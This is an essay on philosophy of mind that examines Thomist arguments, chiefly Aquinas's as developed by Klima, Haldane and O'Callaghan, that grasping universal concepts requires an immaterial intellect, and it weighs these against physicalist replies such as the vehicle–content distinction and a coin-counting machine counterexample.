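# Can an immaterial intellect explain universal concepts? Thomist and physicalist accounts of thought

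## Matter, form, intellect and universals

The thought that every triangle has three sides is about all triangles, including those that nobody will ever draw. The person thinking it has encountered only some of them, each with a particular size and place. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about what in the thinker could make the thought apply to all triangles. They call what all triangles have in common a universal, and they use the same word for a concept that applies equally to every triangle.

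Thomists, who follow the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, hold that people can think about universals, such as triangles in general, only because the human intellect is not a bodily organ and does not work through one. By intellect they mean the power to form concepts, judge and reason, as distinct from sensing and imagining. Physicalists hold that everything about the mind is physical or is determined by physical facts, so for them the brain thinks about triangles in general, just as it registers a particular triangle. The Thomist position draws on a picture of nature that goes back to Aristotle, and several of its terms now mean something else in ordinary English.

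### Matter, form and substance

For Aristotle, a thing's matter is the stuff it consists of, and its form is what makes it the kind of thing it is. The matter of a bronze statue is the bronze, and its form is the shape. But form covers much more than shape. Klima (2009), in *Aquinas on the Materiality of the Human Soul*, suggests taking a form to be whatever makes a simple statement about a thing true. The whiteness of a sheet of paper makes "this sheet is white" true, and the heat of a kettle makes "this kettle is hot" true. We can say this without knowing whether heat is a basic quality, as Aristotle believed, or a rapid motion of particles, which is a question for physics.

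A substance is a thing that exists in its own right, such as a dog. The brown of the dog's coat is not a substance, because it exists only as a feature of the dog. A heap of stones is not a substance either. Klima argues in *MAN=BODY+SOUL* that we can count the heap as one, but it is several beings in the sense in which each stone is one.

For Aquinas, a thing's substantial form is what makes it exist at all, as the kind of thing it is. A dog can go grey and still exist, but if it loses its substantial form, only a carcass is left. The shape of a bronze statue is not a substantial form, because the bronze existed before the sculptor shaped it and would still exist if the statue were melted.

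Pasnau's *Mind and Hylomorphism* sets out medieval arguments for substantial forms, against the view that a body is just its smaller parts in some arrangement, as a Tinkertoy house is just Tinkertoys. John Buridan, writing in the fourteenth century, imagined earth turning into water, water into grass and grass into a horse. If only the arrangement of the matter changes, he argued, then nothing new ever comes into being, and a donkey is a stone that has taken on a different look. A substantial form would also settle where one thing stops and the next begins, for instance when the grain in a donkey's gut becomes part of the donkey. Pasnau does not find these arguments decisive, since the boundaries of donkeys might be a brute fact or a convention. He adds that medieval authors took substantial forms to be causes with physical and biological effects, and that modern physics and biology have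 no place for such causes. Klima's notion of form therefore requires much less than the one most medieval philosophers held, since a reader can grant that something makes "this is a dog" true without granting an extra cause at work inside the dog.

### The soul as form and as something that exists

Aquinas uses "soul" for whatever makes a living thing alive, so even worms and plants have souls. For a living thing, to live is to exist, so its soul is also that by which it exists, which is its substantial form. A physicalist could accept nearly all of this because, as Klima says, "soul" on this account looks like nothing more than an old-fashioned name for the organic structure of a body's matter.

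Aquinas differs from the materialist in a claim about human souls only, which Klima explains by distinguishing that which exists from that by which something else exists. A sheet of paper is something that exists. Its whiteness is only that by which the sheet is white, and for the whiteness to exist is just for the sheet to be white. A dog's soul is likewise only that by which the dog is alive, and it ends when the dog does. On Aquinas's view, the human soul is both that by which a human body is alive and itself something that exists, or in his term, subsistent. In *The Union of the Soul with the Body*, a question of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas writes that the soul shares with the body's matter the very existence in which it subsists, so there is one existence and not two. At death, he thinks, the soul stops being that by which a body lives but keeps its existence.

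A thing can be subsistent without being complete. In the preceding question of the same work, *The Essence of the Human Soul*, Aquinas compares the soul to a hand. A hand is not a feature of something in the way that whiteness is, but it is still only a part of a human being. The soul is likewise only a part of a man. Aquinas argues that the person who understands is the same person who sees and feels, and that seeing and feeling need a body, so the body belongs to the person. Elsewhere, in a passage that Pasnau quotes, he concludes from this that Abraham's soul is not Abraham.

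Four centuries later, René Descartes did identify himself with his mind. He thought a human being consists of two joined substances, an unextended mind that thinks and an extended body that does not. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him in a letter how a thing that only thinks could move a body. Thomists usually answer that her question does not arise for them, because soul and body make up one substance, as form and matter do everywhere in nature. Otte (2025), in *Thomist Anthropology and the Problem of Causal Interface*, argues that this may explain why a human being is one thing, but not how an act of will that no organ performs could move an arm. Otte shows that Aquinas himself saw a difficulty here. He asked how angels could move bodies with which they have so little in common, and he thought the human soul moves the coarser parts of the body by way of the finer ones. Klima concedes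 that there is a question about the "interface" between a living brain and an immaterial intellect, but compares it to the passing of information between modules of a single system. The comparison doesn't explain how the link works, so Otte's argument seems stronger. Aquinas and Descartes disagree about what a person is, but they are closer on Elisabeth's question than Thomists tend to admit.

The distinction between the two ways of existing shows that Aquinas's position is consistent, but it gives no reason to think that any form does exist in both ways. To show that, Aquinas relies on the principle that a thing acts in the way it exists. If the soul has an activity in which no bodily organ takes part, then it must have an existence that does not depend on the body, and Aquinas thinks that understanding is such an activity. In Klima's words, "we do not think with our brains"; the brain supplies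 highly processed sensory information, and the intellect thinks. Aquinas therefore needs to show that understanding uses no bodily organ, and the argument for this that Klima considers the most promising starts from our knowledge of universals.

### Concepts and images

That argument starts from a contrast between having a concept and having a picture in the mind. Thomists call a sensory image in imagination or memory a phantasm and regard phantasms as bodily. *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Feser, 2013) collects the standard examples from Thomist logic textbooks.

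G. H. Joyce gives the example of a circle on a blackboard. The circle someone sees has a definite size and place, and so does any circle they picture later. The concept of a circle leaves out size and place, and it applies to every circle ever drawn. Similarly, a mental picture of a man must give him some height and hair colour, while the concept of a man applies to all men.

Celestine Bittle's example illustrates that an idea can be clear even when we can't picture its object. Most people can picture five trees in a row, but almost no one can picture exactly fifty, and picturing exactly 5,000 is impossible. Yet the idea of 5,000 trees is as clear as the idea of five, and nobody has trouble grasping that 5,000 is one more than 4,999. Descartes made the same point with a thousand-sided figure. In imagination it looks like a ten-thousand-sided figure or a circle, but a geometer can say exactly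 how it differs from both.

These examples do establish that having a concept is different from having a picture. The circle shows that concepts are general while pictures are particular, and the trees and the thousand-sided figure show that a concept can be exact when the picture is blurred. Some concepts have no picture of their own. Someone thinking about law may imagine the printed word "law", but the word's appearance has no natural connection with law.

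Aquinas held that in this life people never think without some phantasm, or sensory image, which he took to be related to understanding roughly as colour is related to sight. On this view, the body supplies the images that the intellect works on but is not the organ of understanding. He attributed the tiredness that follows hard thinking to fatigue in the sensory powers that prepare these images. Thomists therefore expect thinking to depend on the brain, so the fact that it does will not by itself decide between the Thomist and physicalist accounts.

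### What Thomists count as bodily

Most arguments against physicalism today have a different starting point from the Thomist one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor listed three features of the mind that seem hard to reconcile with a material world: some mental states are conscious, some are about things, and some mental processes are rational. Critics now tend to focus on the first two, asking how a brain could produce the taste of coffee or how a pattern of nerve cells could be about Paris.

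Aquinas and his followers raise only the problem of rationality. In *The Essence of the Human Soul*, Aquinas treats sensing as something the body does, because the eye changes physically when it sees. He says that anger and joy also come with bodily changes. As evidence that the intellect is different, he says that very strong stimuli damage the senses, as a glaring light damages the eye, whereas understanding the most intelligible things makes the intellect better able to understand easier ones.

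Feser treats simple "aboutness" as bodily for a similar reason. The phosphorus in a match head has a built-in direction towards flame and heat, a dog's desire for food is directed towards the food, and both are material. He argues that feelings and aboutness came to look immaterial only after Descartes and others redescribed matter as colourless particles without ends or directions. According to Feser, the dog lacks concepts, and so cannot combine them into judgements or reason from one judgement to another.

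Feser and physicalists both attribute sensation to the body, but their agreement is limited because Feser attributes more to matter than most physicalists do. A physicalist may well deny that a match head is directed towards anything, and say only that striking it usually causes a flame. Feser's case for leaving sensation to the body rests partly on his richer conception of matter. Still, a complete neuroscientific account of pain would give a Thomist no reason to abandon any part of their position.

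### Physicalism, and the difference between vehicle and content

Physicalists disagree about how the mind is physical. According to the identity theory, each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, regardless of what carries it out. A mousetrap is anything that catches mice, whether by a spring or by glue, and for a functionalist pain is likewise whatever state results from injury and leads to wincing and avoidance. Feser notes that one version of functionalism models mental states on the states of a computer. On the identity theory, the concept of a triangle would be some state of nerve cells, while for a functionalist it would be whatever state tends to result from triangles and leads the thinker to count three corners and expect three sides.

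On a physicalist account, a concept is a particular state in a particular brain, which raises the question of how it can also be general. Physicalists reply by distinguishing the vehicle, which is the state that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. The word "triangle" on a page is black, a centimetre or two long, and in only one place, yet it applies to all triangles. Inferring that the vehicle must have a property because the content has it is a mistake that philosophers call the content fallacy.

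An example of Feser's shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that whenever people thought of circles, their brain activity traced out a circle. That pattern would have a size and a location, and it would be slightly oval. Feser concludes that it could not be the concept of a circle, since the concept is perfectly general and perfectly definite. A physicalist can accept his description of the pattern and reject the conclusion, because the pattern only has to represent circles in general, without being general or perfectly round itself. Whether it represents them might depend on what causes it and how the rest of the brain uses it. For the same reason, the row of trees and the thousand-sided figure count against the view that concepts are pictures, which few physicalists hold, but leave open whether concepts are brain states of another sort.

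The physicalist's comparison with printed words does not settle the matter. Klima accepts that words are both material and universal, but he holds that they get their generality from the concepts of the people who use them, and that concepts cannot get theirs in the same way. The physicalist therefore still has to explain what gives a brain state general content in the first place. The thought that every triangle has three sides shows how fine-grained this explanation must be. It combines two concepts, having three angles and having three sides, which apply to exactly the same figures. Feser takes from the philosopher John Haldane the objection that a causal account will have trouble telling these concepts apart, since anything that could trigger one would also be there to trigger the other.

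### Three views of universals

The dispute so far has been about the thinker. An older dispute is about whether anything outside the mind corresponds to a universal concept, and Klima's encyclopedia article *The Medieval Problem of Universals* (2000) introduces it with a proof about a triangle inscribed in a semicircle, with the diameter as one side. A line from the opposite corner to the centre divides the triangle into two smaller ones, each with two equal sides, because those sides are radii. Equal sides mean equal base angles, so the angle at the opposite corner equals the sum of the other two angles of the large triangle. All three add up to 180 degrees, so that corner is a right angle. The proof uses one drawing but holds for every triangle of this sort. It does not hold exactly even for the drawing, whose lines are jagged and unequal under a magnifying glass.

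Plato answered that the proof concerns a perfect triangle that exists apart from all drawings and that only the understanding can grasp. He thought drawings are triangles insofar as they imitate it. But every triangle has either at least two equal sides or no equal sides. A model for all triangles could be neither kind, so it could not be a triangle.

Aquinas denied that anything universal exists outside the mind, except for the ideas in God's mind that nearly all medieval thinkers accepted. Brower, in *Aquinas on the Problem of Universals*, quotes him as saying that the humanity of Socrates and the humanity of Plato are two, just as two white things have two whitenesses. The two humanities resemble each other. The intellect can consider humanity without regard to whose it is or whether it exists in a man or in a mind, and in doing so it forms one concept common to all human beings. Thomists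 call a nature considered in this way "the nature taken absolutely", and they call forming the concept from phantasms "abstraction".

William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century nominalist, went further. He held that Socrates has no humanity distinct from himself, so there is nothing in the two men for the mind to consider apart from the men themselves. In his view, they are alike simply by being what they are, and the only general things are signs, namely words and concepts that stand for many things.

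Labels such as "realist" and "nominalist" fit these positions badly. Brower lists scholars who have called Aquinas a realist about universals, a nominalist, something in between and plain inconsistent. Aquinas and Ockham both make the mind responsible for generality but differ over what this proves, which matters more than the labels to the question of what thinks. Ockham believed that the human soul is immaterial, but Pasnau reports that he believed it on faith. Ockham thought that someone relying on reason and experience alone would take thinking to be the work of a form that has extension and perishes with the body. Conversely, the twentieth-century philosopher David Armstrong was a physicalist who believed in real universals. A theory of universals therefore does not determine a theory of the intellect, and an argument that the intellect is immaterial needs a further premise about what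 matter can and cannot do.

### Universality and reliability

Explaining how a thought can be about every triangle, whether in Thomist or physicalist terms, would not explain why people's thoughts about triangles are so often true. Someone who believes that every triangle has a right angle is thinking about all triangles, as much as Euclid was, but is wrong. Conversely, accuracy may not require a general concept. A machine might sort triangular blocks from square ones for years without a mistake, and Thomists and functionalists would still disagree about whether it had any concept of a triangle.

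How concepts can be universal is a separate question from why human judgement is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce mostly true judgements in some range of circumstances. Thomists have tended to answer the two together, because they hold that the intellect takes in what a thing is when it forms a concept, and that error enters afterwards, when people combine concepts into judgements. Physicalists usually answer them separately, explaining general content by the causes and uses of brain states, and reliability by learning and natural selection. Each side can succeed on one question and fail on the other. An immaterial intellect might still be wrong about most things, since being immaterial does not in itself rule that out, and a brain might get most things right even if no one could say what makes its states general.

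## Aquinas on knowing what a stone is

Someone who picks up a stone on a beach feels its weight and sees its colour. They also know what a stone is, and that knowledge applies equally to every other stone. In article 5 of question 75 of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas uses this general knowledge to argue that the soul, unlike a body, contains no matter. One of his reasons is that a soul containing matter could know this stone or that stone but never what a stone is.

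### The argument of article 5

Aquinas begins with the principle that how something is received depends on the receiver. Water, for example, is square in a square tank and round in a barrel. He then treats knowledge as a kind of receiving, since on his view we know a thing by having its form in us.

A knower can have the form of a stone without having a stone in the head. Aristotle compared sensing to the way wax takes on the shape of a signet ring without the gold. Klima more recently compared knowing to a music disc, whose surface carries a song as a pattern of tiny pits. The disc has the song's form in the sense that it encodes the song, and Klima thinks a knower's having the form of a stone need be no more mysterious.

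Aquinas then argues that the intellect knows the nature of a stone absolutely, that is, simply as a stone, whichever stone it may be. The form must therefore be in the intellect without anything that would make it the form of one particular stone. But on his view, matter is what makes a form individual. Two pebbles of the same kind are two because the form exists in two portions of matter. If the intellect had matter in it, it would receive every form as the form of some individual, and it would know only individuals. Aquinas thinks that sight and touch are limited to individuals in this way because they receive forms in bodily organs. Since people do know what a stone is, he concludes that the intellect has no matter.

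He uses the same argument in the second book of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, this time to show that the intellect is not a body, and explains how matter makes forms individual. The forms of two fires differ only because they are in different parts of matter, and matter has different parts only because it takes up space. A body spreads whatever it receives over its own extension, which makes what it receives individual. If the intellect were a body, it would therefore understand particular fires but not fire in general.

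In his *Disputed Questions on the Soul* (translated in 1949), Aquinas says that the intellect leaves out more of an object than the senses do. The eye receives a stone's form without its matter, because no part of the stone enters the eye. The intellect also leaves out all the conditions that individuate the stone, such as its size and place, and Aquinas thinks it could not understand universals otherwise. Because he denies that anything in nature is universal, he has to hold that the knower leaves these conditions out.

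### The charge of a content fallacy

Joseph Novak in 1987 and Robert Pasnau in 1998 objected that Aquinas commits the content fallacy. O'Callaghan (2015), in *The Immaterial Soul and Its Discontents*, treats the two objections as one. The objection is that a thought that leaves out a stone's matter may still have matter of its own, just as a thought about a red car is not red. Novak mainly attacked Aquinas's argument that the soul cannot perish, which relies on article 5. Pasnau, who named the fallacy, found it in several of Aquinas's arguments, including the one in article 5.

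This objection applies easily to some of the neighbouring arguments in the *Summa contra Gentiles*. Aquinas says that a body can contain something only by matching its size, whereas the intellect grasps large and small things alike with the whole of itself, but a postage stamp can show a mountain. He says that contraries such as hot and cold exclude each other in matter, whereas the intellect understands each through the other, but the words "hot" and "cold" can appear side by side on a page. He also says that a universal covers a potential infinity of individuals and that no finite body has infinite power, but the three-word phrase "every whole number" covers infinitely many numbers.

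Article 5 is harder to attack, because the principle about receiving seems to justify the step that Novak and Pasnau reject. If matter makes whatever it receives individual, then a brain that received the form of a stone would have it as an individual form, in one head at one time. A physicalist can accept this and answer, as with Feser's oval pattern of brain activity, that a particular state may still represent something general.

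Aquinas's own view of the intellect sharpens the difficulty. In the next question, he argues that each human being has their own intellect. Socrates and Plato therefore have two distinct concepts of a stone, each of which represents stones in general. So an individual state can have general content, at least when it is immaterial. Thomists reply that a state is tied to individual objects by being individual through matter, not merely by being individual. The replies to Novak and Pasnau are best judged by whether they give a reason to believe this disputed claim.

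### Haldane's repair

John Haldane accepted that the argument commits the fallacy as Aquinas wrote it, and in 2006 he proposed a repair. He summarised the argument as follows. Universal natures are part of what makes an act of thinking the act it is. No property that exists in matter is universal, so these natures, as we conceive them, do not exist in matter. Whatever has immaterial things as its essential constituents is itself immaterial. This last claim risks the fallacy, because a critic can say that the universal nature is only what the act represents.

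Haldane answered by denying that the act and its content are two things. On his proposal, when someone sees a red patch, no inner vehicle carries the content "red patch"; the presentation of a particular to the senses just is a particular state of the sensory system. Likewise, the presentation of a universal to the intellect just is the occurrence of something universal, and therefore immaterial. If content and vehicle are not distinct, inferring the nature of one from the other is not a fallacy.

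O'Callaghan objects that this proves too much. The concept of a dog includes being able to bark. If the act of thinking has every feature of its content, the act of thinking about dogs can bark. Haldane might reply by using Gottlob Frege's distinction between the marks of a concept and its properties. The marks are the features that things must have to fall under the concept, such as being able to bark. The properties are features of the concept itself, such as being universal. But someone who says that the concept is universal while dogs bark has distinguished the concept from what it presents, and Haldane gave up that distinction.

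The objection about barking may not be decisive. Haldane could say that the content is the nature of a dog as someone conceives it, and that natures, like concepts, do not bark. O'Callaghan's other objection is stronger, because it concerns universality, which Haldane's argument depends on. If the act is immaterial because its content is universal and the act is the content, then the act is universal too, and so, by the same reasoning, is the soul whose act it is. But Aquinas thought there were as many human souls as human beings. Acts of thinking also seem to be particular. Someone who thought about dogs yesterday and thinks about them today has performed two acts, just as someone who sits down on both days has. Haldane could reply that the acts are universal only in what they present, but that would again separate vehicle from content. As O'Callaghan notes, Haldane may care less about agreeing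 with Aquinas than about refuting physicalism. Even so, it is awkward to offer physicalists an argument that implies each person's soul is a universal.

### What the intellect is thinking about

Aquinas holds that when we think about stones, we think about their nature, which exists in stones. That nature is universal only as it exists in the intellect, so universality is a feature of the concept and not part of what a stone is. O'Callaghan believes that Novak, Pasnau and Haldane all misread Aquinas as holding that when someone thinks about stones, the object of thought is an immaterial universal.

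The nature of a stone isn't immaterial either. To understand what a dog is, a person has to understand that dogs have bodies with some mass and some location, leaving out only which mass and which location. Aquinas calls matter considered this way "undesignated", as opposed to the designated matter that belongs to one dog here and now. O'Callaghan points out that if Aquinas did infer the soul's features from the features of the content, he would have had to conclude that the soul consists of undesignated matter. No such stuff exists, since there are only particular bodies, which we can think about without specifying everything about them.

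Aquinas also accuses the Platonists of roughly the reverse of the content fallacy. They saw that we think universally and inferred that the things we think about must be universals. O'Callaghan finds it hard to believe that a philosopher so alert to this mistake would commit the content fallacy in the same discussion. Pasnau's own description of the doctrine is fairly close to O'Callaghan's. In *Abstract Truth in Thomas Aquinas*, he says that the proper objects of the intellect are the natures of material things, which the intellect conceives universally by abstraction.

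O'Callaghan is probably right that Aquinas did not treat the object of thought as an immaterial thing. If so, Aquinas's argument avoids one bad inference, but that does not make it a good argument. On O'Callaghan's reading, Aquinas asks what would happen if our capacity to understand were material. Its acts would then be individual through matter, as sensations are. A sensation is directed at one particular to the exclusion of others, so it cannot be directed at stones simply as stones. The argument depends on the claim that any cognitive act in matter must be directed at a particular, and sensation is the only evidence offered for it. A physicalist will say that nervous systems form concepts as well as sense, and that these are different activities.

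### Universality as a shared property

Feser offers a shorter way out. He reads Aquinas as arguing that the objects of thought have a certain property, that anything with this property is immaterial, and that thoughts have it too. The property is universality. Just as the universal *circle* applies to every circle without exception, so do the thoughts about circles that we have when doing geometry. If the universal could not do this while being material, neither could the thoughts. (Feser reads James Ross's argument from the definiteness of thought in the same way, with definiteness as the shared property.)

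An argument of this form is valid, and it avoids the content fallacy because it has an explicit premise that thoughts have the property. But "applies to" has two meanings. The universal *circle* applies to every circle in the sense that all circles have it in common. That gives some reason to call it immaterial, since a piece of matter is in one place and circles are in many. A thought about circles applies to every circle in the sense that it is about them all, or true of them all. A geometer's thought is not something that all circles have in common, so the reason for calling the universal immaterial does not carry over to the thought.

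In this second sense, the printed word "circle" also applies to every circle. Feser could reply, as Klima does, that words only get their generality from something else. He would then have to say that the relevant property is being general without getting that generality from anything else, and that nothing material can have this property. This may be true, but it needs a proof, which Klima tries to provide.

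### Klima's twelve steps

Klima turns the question round. Instead of asking why a general representation must be immaterial, he asks why a material representation should be singular, because the senses are easier to understand than the intellect. A person's visual field has patches of colour in a certain arrangement, and the pattern of cells firing in the retina encodes that arrangement. On this account, the spatial features of the sense organ are what carry the information that a thing is here and not there. To form a universal concept, the intellect must cut that part out of the code. Klima concludes that it needs a medium that has no dimensions with which to encode dimensions. He sets the argument out in twelve steps, which in slightly simpler words are these:

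1. A cognitive power represents individuals as individuals, as a result of their natural action on it, if and only if it represents what makes them individual.
2. Designated matter makes them individual.
3. So the power represents individuals as individuals if and only if it represents their designated matter.
4. Designated matter is matter under particular dimensions, here and now.
5. So the power represents individuals as individuals if and only if it represents their matter under those dimensions.
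6. Such dimensions are features that more than one sense perceives directly, as we both see and feel the shape of a sugar cube.
7. When features of this kind come to be represented through the natural action of the things that have them, only corresponding spatial and temporal features can represent them.
8. So a power represents individuals as individuals if and only if it represents their matter under particular dimensions by its own corresponding spatial and temporal features.
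9. A cognitive power with spatial and temporal features of its own is material.
10. So a cognitive power represents individuals as individuals if and only if it is material.
11. The human intellect does not represent individuals as individuals, but represents them universally.
12. So the human intellect is immaterial.

Several of these steps are open to doubt. Pasnau questioned whether the senses represent what makes a thing individual. If the book on the table were swapped for an exact copy, someone looking at it would see just what he saw before, so he does not see whatever makes the two books different. Klima answered that two books in view together must appear in different places, and that telling apart two books seen one after the other requires memory. This reply seems fair, but it means that the senses register a thing's position, which another thing could later occupy.

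Pasnau also suspected that step 11 was circular. Aquinas holds that the intellect cannot directly grasp material individuals, but he infers this from its immateriality, which Klima is trying to prove. Klima replied that he needs only the much weaker claim that the intellect sometimes represents things universally and, when it does, leaves out what makes them individual. Step 11 is not circular if it is read this way.

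Klima calls step 7 the crucial premise. He thinks it is a plausible law of nature that senses use spatial features to represent spatial features, though he does not claim that this is logically necessary. The retina fits this law well, but a laser range-finder fits it badly, since it can store the distance to a wall as an electrical charge, and a larger charge need not be further away or take up more room. Because the range-finder is still material, it refutes at most Klima's explanation of why only material things represent individuals in this way, not the claim that only material things do so.

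Step 10 has a more serious problem, which remains even if every earlier step is true. Steps 8 and 9 together imply only that a power which represents individuals as individuals is material. Step 10 adds the converse, that a material power represents individuals as individuals, and the conclusion depends on this converse. By step 11, the intellect does not represent individuals as individuals when it thinks universally. We can infer from this that the intellect isn't material only if we know that every material power represents individuals as individuals.

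A mercury thermometer gives a simpler example of the same mistake. It shows the temperature by the length of its column, and anything with a length takes up space, so anything that shows the temperature in this way takes up space. It does not follow that everything that takes up space shows the temperature.

Pasnau noticed that the step was invalid in an earlier version of the proof. Klima answered that he had left out an obvious premise to save room, namely that a cognitive power represents something by its own spatial and temporal features if and only if it has such features. But the step is still invalid with this premise, because a material power could always represent something by its own spatial features without representing the here and now of an individual. The numerals 7 and 4 differ only in shape, and neither shape represents where any particular thing is.

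In the later paper, Klima supplies the missing direction in his comments on the proof. He grants that it may not be logically necessary for concepts that leave out particular dimensions to have an immaterial medium. But he thinks it plausible, as a matter of natural necessity, that any encoding that is produced by processing sensory information and has spatial and temporal features of its own will carry information about the individuality of its objects. The conclusion follows if this premise is added, but the argument then depends on the premise, which is worth testing on a case.

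### A machine that counts coins

Suppose someone tips a handful of coins into a machine. The coins slide down a chute one at a time, and each pushes a lever that turns a wheel one notch. After seven coins the wheel stands at 7, whichever coins they were and whether they had been lying in a heap or in a row.

The wheel has a size and a place, and the coins turned it by their own natural action on the machine. Yet nobody could work out from its final position where any coin had been lying, because many different arrangements of coins lead to the same position. The machine removes information about individual coins mechanically, without a medium that lacks dimensions. Klima's premise is therefore false as a claim about physical encodings in general.

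A Thomist may object that the machine is an artefact whose wheel stands for seven only because its makers read it that way. This is a good objection to the claim that the wheel has a concept of seven. But Klima's premise is about what information an encoding carries, and whether the wheel preserves the arrangement of the coins does not depend on how anyone reads it. If he restricts the premise to natural processes in animals, he needs a reason to think that nerve cells cannot do what a lever and a wheel can.

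He might also say that physical traces never completely vanish. The chute is a little warmer after the seventh coin, and a microscope might reveal which coin scratched it. But if every trace of a cause represents that cause, then an immaterial intellect's concepts represent particulars too. The intellect forms its concept of a stone from particular sensory images, and as O'Callaghan says, each of its acts takes place at a particular time. Klima would not say that a thought about stones in general is about last Tuesday because someone had it last Tuesday. A physicalist can likewise say that a brain state isn't about a particular place and time just because it occurs there and then.

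The machine shows that a state can take up space without being about anything in its particular place, so the fact that the brain takes up space cannot by itself rule out general thoughts. The machine does not show that a concept can be material, because it would count buttons as readily as coins and can do nothing with the number it reaches. Recordings from nerve cells are relevant to whether the brain has states that, like the wheel's, do not depend on arrangement.

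Klima also argues, more briefly, that sensory representation is singular because it is material, and that materiality therefore implies singularity. But on his own account of the retina, being material is only part of the explanation. The firing pattern represents where things are because its layout corresponds to theirs. For example, a street map and a card that reads "412 houses" are both made of paper, but only the map shows where the houses are.

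### Two senses of "immaterial"

O'Callaghan also thinks that even if the argument in article 5 succeeds, it proves nothing that a physicalist has to deny. This would surprise many people who use the article against physicalism.

O'Callaghan's evidence is the structure of Aquinas's article, which gives two arguments that the soul has no matter. The first concerns souls in general, including those of dogs and oak trees, and the second, about knowing stones, concerns only human souls. In the first, Aquinas says that a soul is a form, and that a form is what makes matter actually be something, so matter cannot be one of its parts. In this sense every form is immaterial, even the shape of a bronze ball, because a form is not the matter of the thing it belongs to. O'Callaghan calls this "benign" immaterialism. The "malignant" kind, as a physicalist might see it, is the claim that the soul is a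 thing that exists in its own right without matter, as Aquinas supposed an angel to be.

O'Callaghan argues that Aquinas cannot have meant the malignant kind in article 5, since he had already denied in article 3 that the souls of other animals exist in their own right. In article 2, Aquinas argues that the human soul does exist in its own right, based on the range of things the intellect can know. In article 6 he combines the two results to show that the soul outlives the body. This sequence would make little sense if articles 2 and 5 had the same conclusion, as Haldane supposed. So article 2 contains the argument that physicalists need to answer. Haldane thought that argument was unsound and could not be fixed, and O'Callaghan does not try to defend it.

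This is a convincing account of what Aquinas set out to prove in article 5, but his argument about stones may prove more. Aquinas says the senses are limited because they receive forms in a bodily organ. He can't be attributing the limits of a dog's senses to matter in its soul, because by his first argument a dog's soul has no matter in it either. So if the comparison with the senses works, it should show that the intellect does not receive forms in an organ, which a physicalist has to deny.

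Aquinas drew this stronger conclusion in his early commentary on Peter Lombard's *Sentences*. In a passage Klima quotes, he gives three reasons for thinking that understanding uses no bodily organ: the intellect can understand all bodily forms, it understands universals although an organ can receive only what is individual, and it understands itself. The *Summa contra Gentiles* also uses the argument about universals to show that the intellect is not a body. So physicalists can't dismiss the argument by pointing out that article 5 has a modest conclusion. They have to reject the claim that whatever an organ receives can represent only individuals, and the coin counter gives them some reason to do so.

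### Wood's verdict

Wood (2020), in *Thomas Aquinas on the immateriality of the human intellect*, assesses arguments of all three kinds: from the variety of things the intellect can know, from its universal way of knowing them, and from its knowledge of itself. The book grew out of a dissertation he wrote under Klima. Wood accepts Aquinas's conclusion but finds that none of the arguments meets the standard philosophers would now expect. He says each can easily be made valid, but only with at least one premise that is hard to defend. Klima's proof has this problem, because the coin counter gives reason to doubt the premise that makes it valid. Pasnau has said that he often suspects there is a good argument from universal concepts, but that he has never seen an entirely persuasive version.

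Wood means more by "immaterial" than the benign sense O'Callaghan finds in article 5. Wood takes Aquinas's claim to be mainly about the way the intellect exists, but he also puts it as the claim that no coordination of bodily parts, states and processes could explain what the intellect does. A physicalist does have to deny that. It is also easier to say what would count against this version, namely an explanation of understanding in terms of the parts of the brain and how they work together.

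His own repair starts from the intellect's knowledge of itself. In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas says that a body can act on itself only by having one part act on another, whereas the intellect understands the whole of itself. The fifth-century philosopher Proclus had given a similar argument, which Aquinas came to know late in life. A body's parts lie in different places, so the whole body can never be in contact with the whole of itself. Pasnau thinks this is a much better argument than the ones Aquinas took from Aristotle. Yet it seems to treat being about something as a kind of physical contact. The sentence "This sentence has five words" is about the whole of itself, though its words don't have to touch each other.

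Wood rebuilds the argument using ideas from three recent philosophers, Elizabeth Anscombe, Thomas Nagel and James Ross, and thinks that this makes it more plausible. Ross argued that some thinking is definite in a way that no physical process can be. If he is right, the case against physicalism need not depend on Aquinas's view that matter makes forms individual, or on whether a bodily organ can represent a stone without representing any stone in particular.

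## Aquinas on the feverish tongue and the range of the intellect

Article 2 of question 75, which O'Callaghan thinks is the argument physicalists need to answer, begins with Aquinas's claim, in *The Essence of the Human Soul*, that people can know the natures of all bodies. Aquinas says a power that can know certain things cannot have any of them in its own nature, because what it already had would keep it from knowing the rest. For example, when a bitter humour (one of the bodily fluids of medieval medicine) coats a sick man's tongue, he can't taste anything sweet, and everything seems bitter to him. Every body has a definite nature, so if the intellect were a body, its own nature would prevent it from knowing all the others.

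Aquinas concludes that the intellect is not a body and does not work through a bodily organ in the way that sight works through the eye. He argues that the nature of an organ would interfere just as the intellect's own nature would if it were a body. He compares this to a liquid in a coloured glass vase, which seems to have the colour of the glass, just as it would if the colour were in the viewer's pupil.

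The argument comes from Aristotle's *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), book III, chapter 4. Aristotle says that because the mind can think everything, it must be unmixed, since anything foreign in it would obstruct it. It can therefore have no nature except the capacity to think. If it were blended with the body, it would be warm or cold, or would have an organ as the senses do. In his commentary, Aquinas compares the mind to the pupil, which can receive every colour because it has none.

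Foster (1991), in *Aquinas on the Immateriality of the Intellect*, calls this Aquinas's preferred argument for the intellect's immateriality. He adds that no opponent forced Aquinas to refine it, since the major Islamic philosophers agreed that the intellectual soul is immaterial, and so, in Aquinas's view, did Plato and Aristotle. Lang (2003), in *Aquinas's Impediment Argument for the Spirituality of the Human Intellect*, concedes that critics can accuse Aquinas's version of lacking rigour.

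### From an operation to a soul that subsists

Aquinas argues that if understanding uses no organ, the soul exists in its own right, because a thing acts in the way it exists. Michael Augros, in Thomas Aquinas College's *The Aquinas Review* (2024), supports this principle with the example of a knife's sharpness. Sharpness can't cut an apple by itself, because it exists only as a feature of the knife that does the cutting.

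Aquinas considers the objection that the soul never thinks without phantasms, which need a body. He answers that an animal also needs things outside it in order to sense, and nobody infers that the animal doesn't exist in its own right. The body likewise provides the intellect with something to think about.

In another reply, Aquinas grants that it is more correct to say that the man understands by means of his soul, as he sees by means of his eye. This makes the inference less secure. If the man is what understands, then understanding could be an activity of the whole human being that uses no organ, and no part of him need be able to exist alone. Aquinas would say that a bodily thing can act only through its body, so an activity without an organ must belong to a part that isn't bodily. Property dualists deny this, because they think a human being is only a living body, some of whose features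 are not physical. Aquinas therefore needs an argument against them as well as against physicalists.

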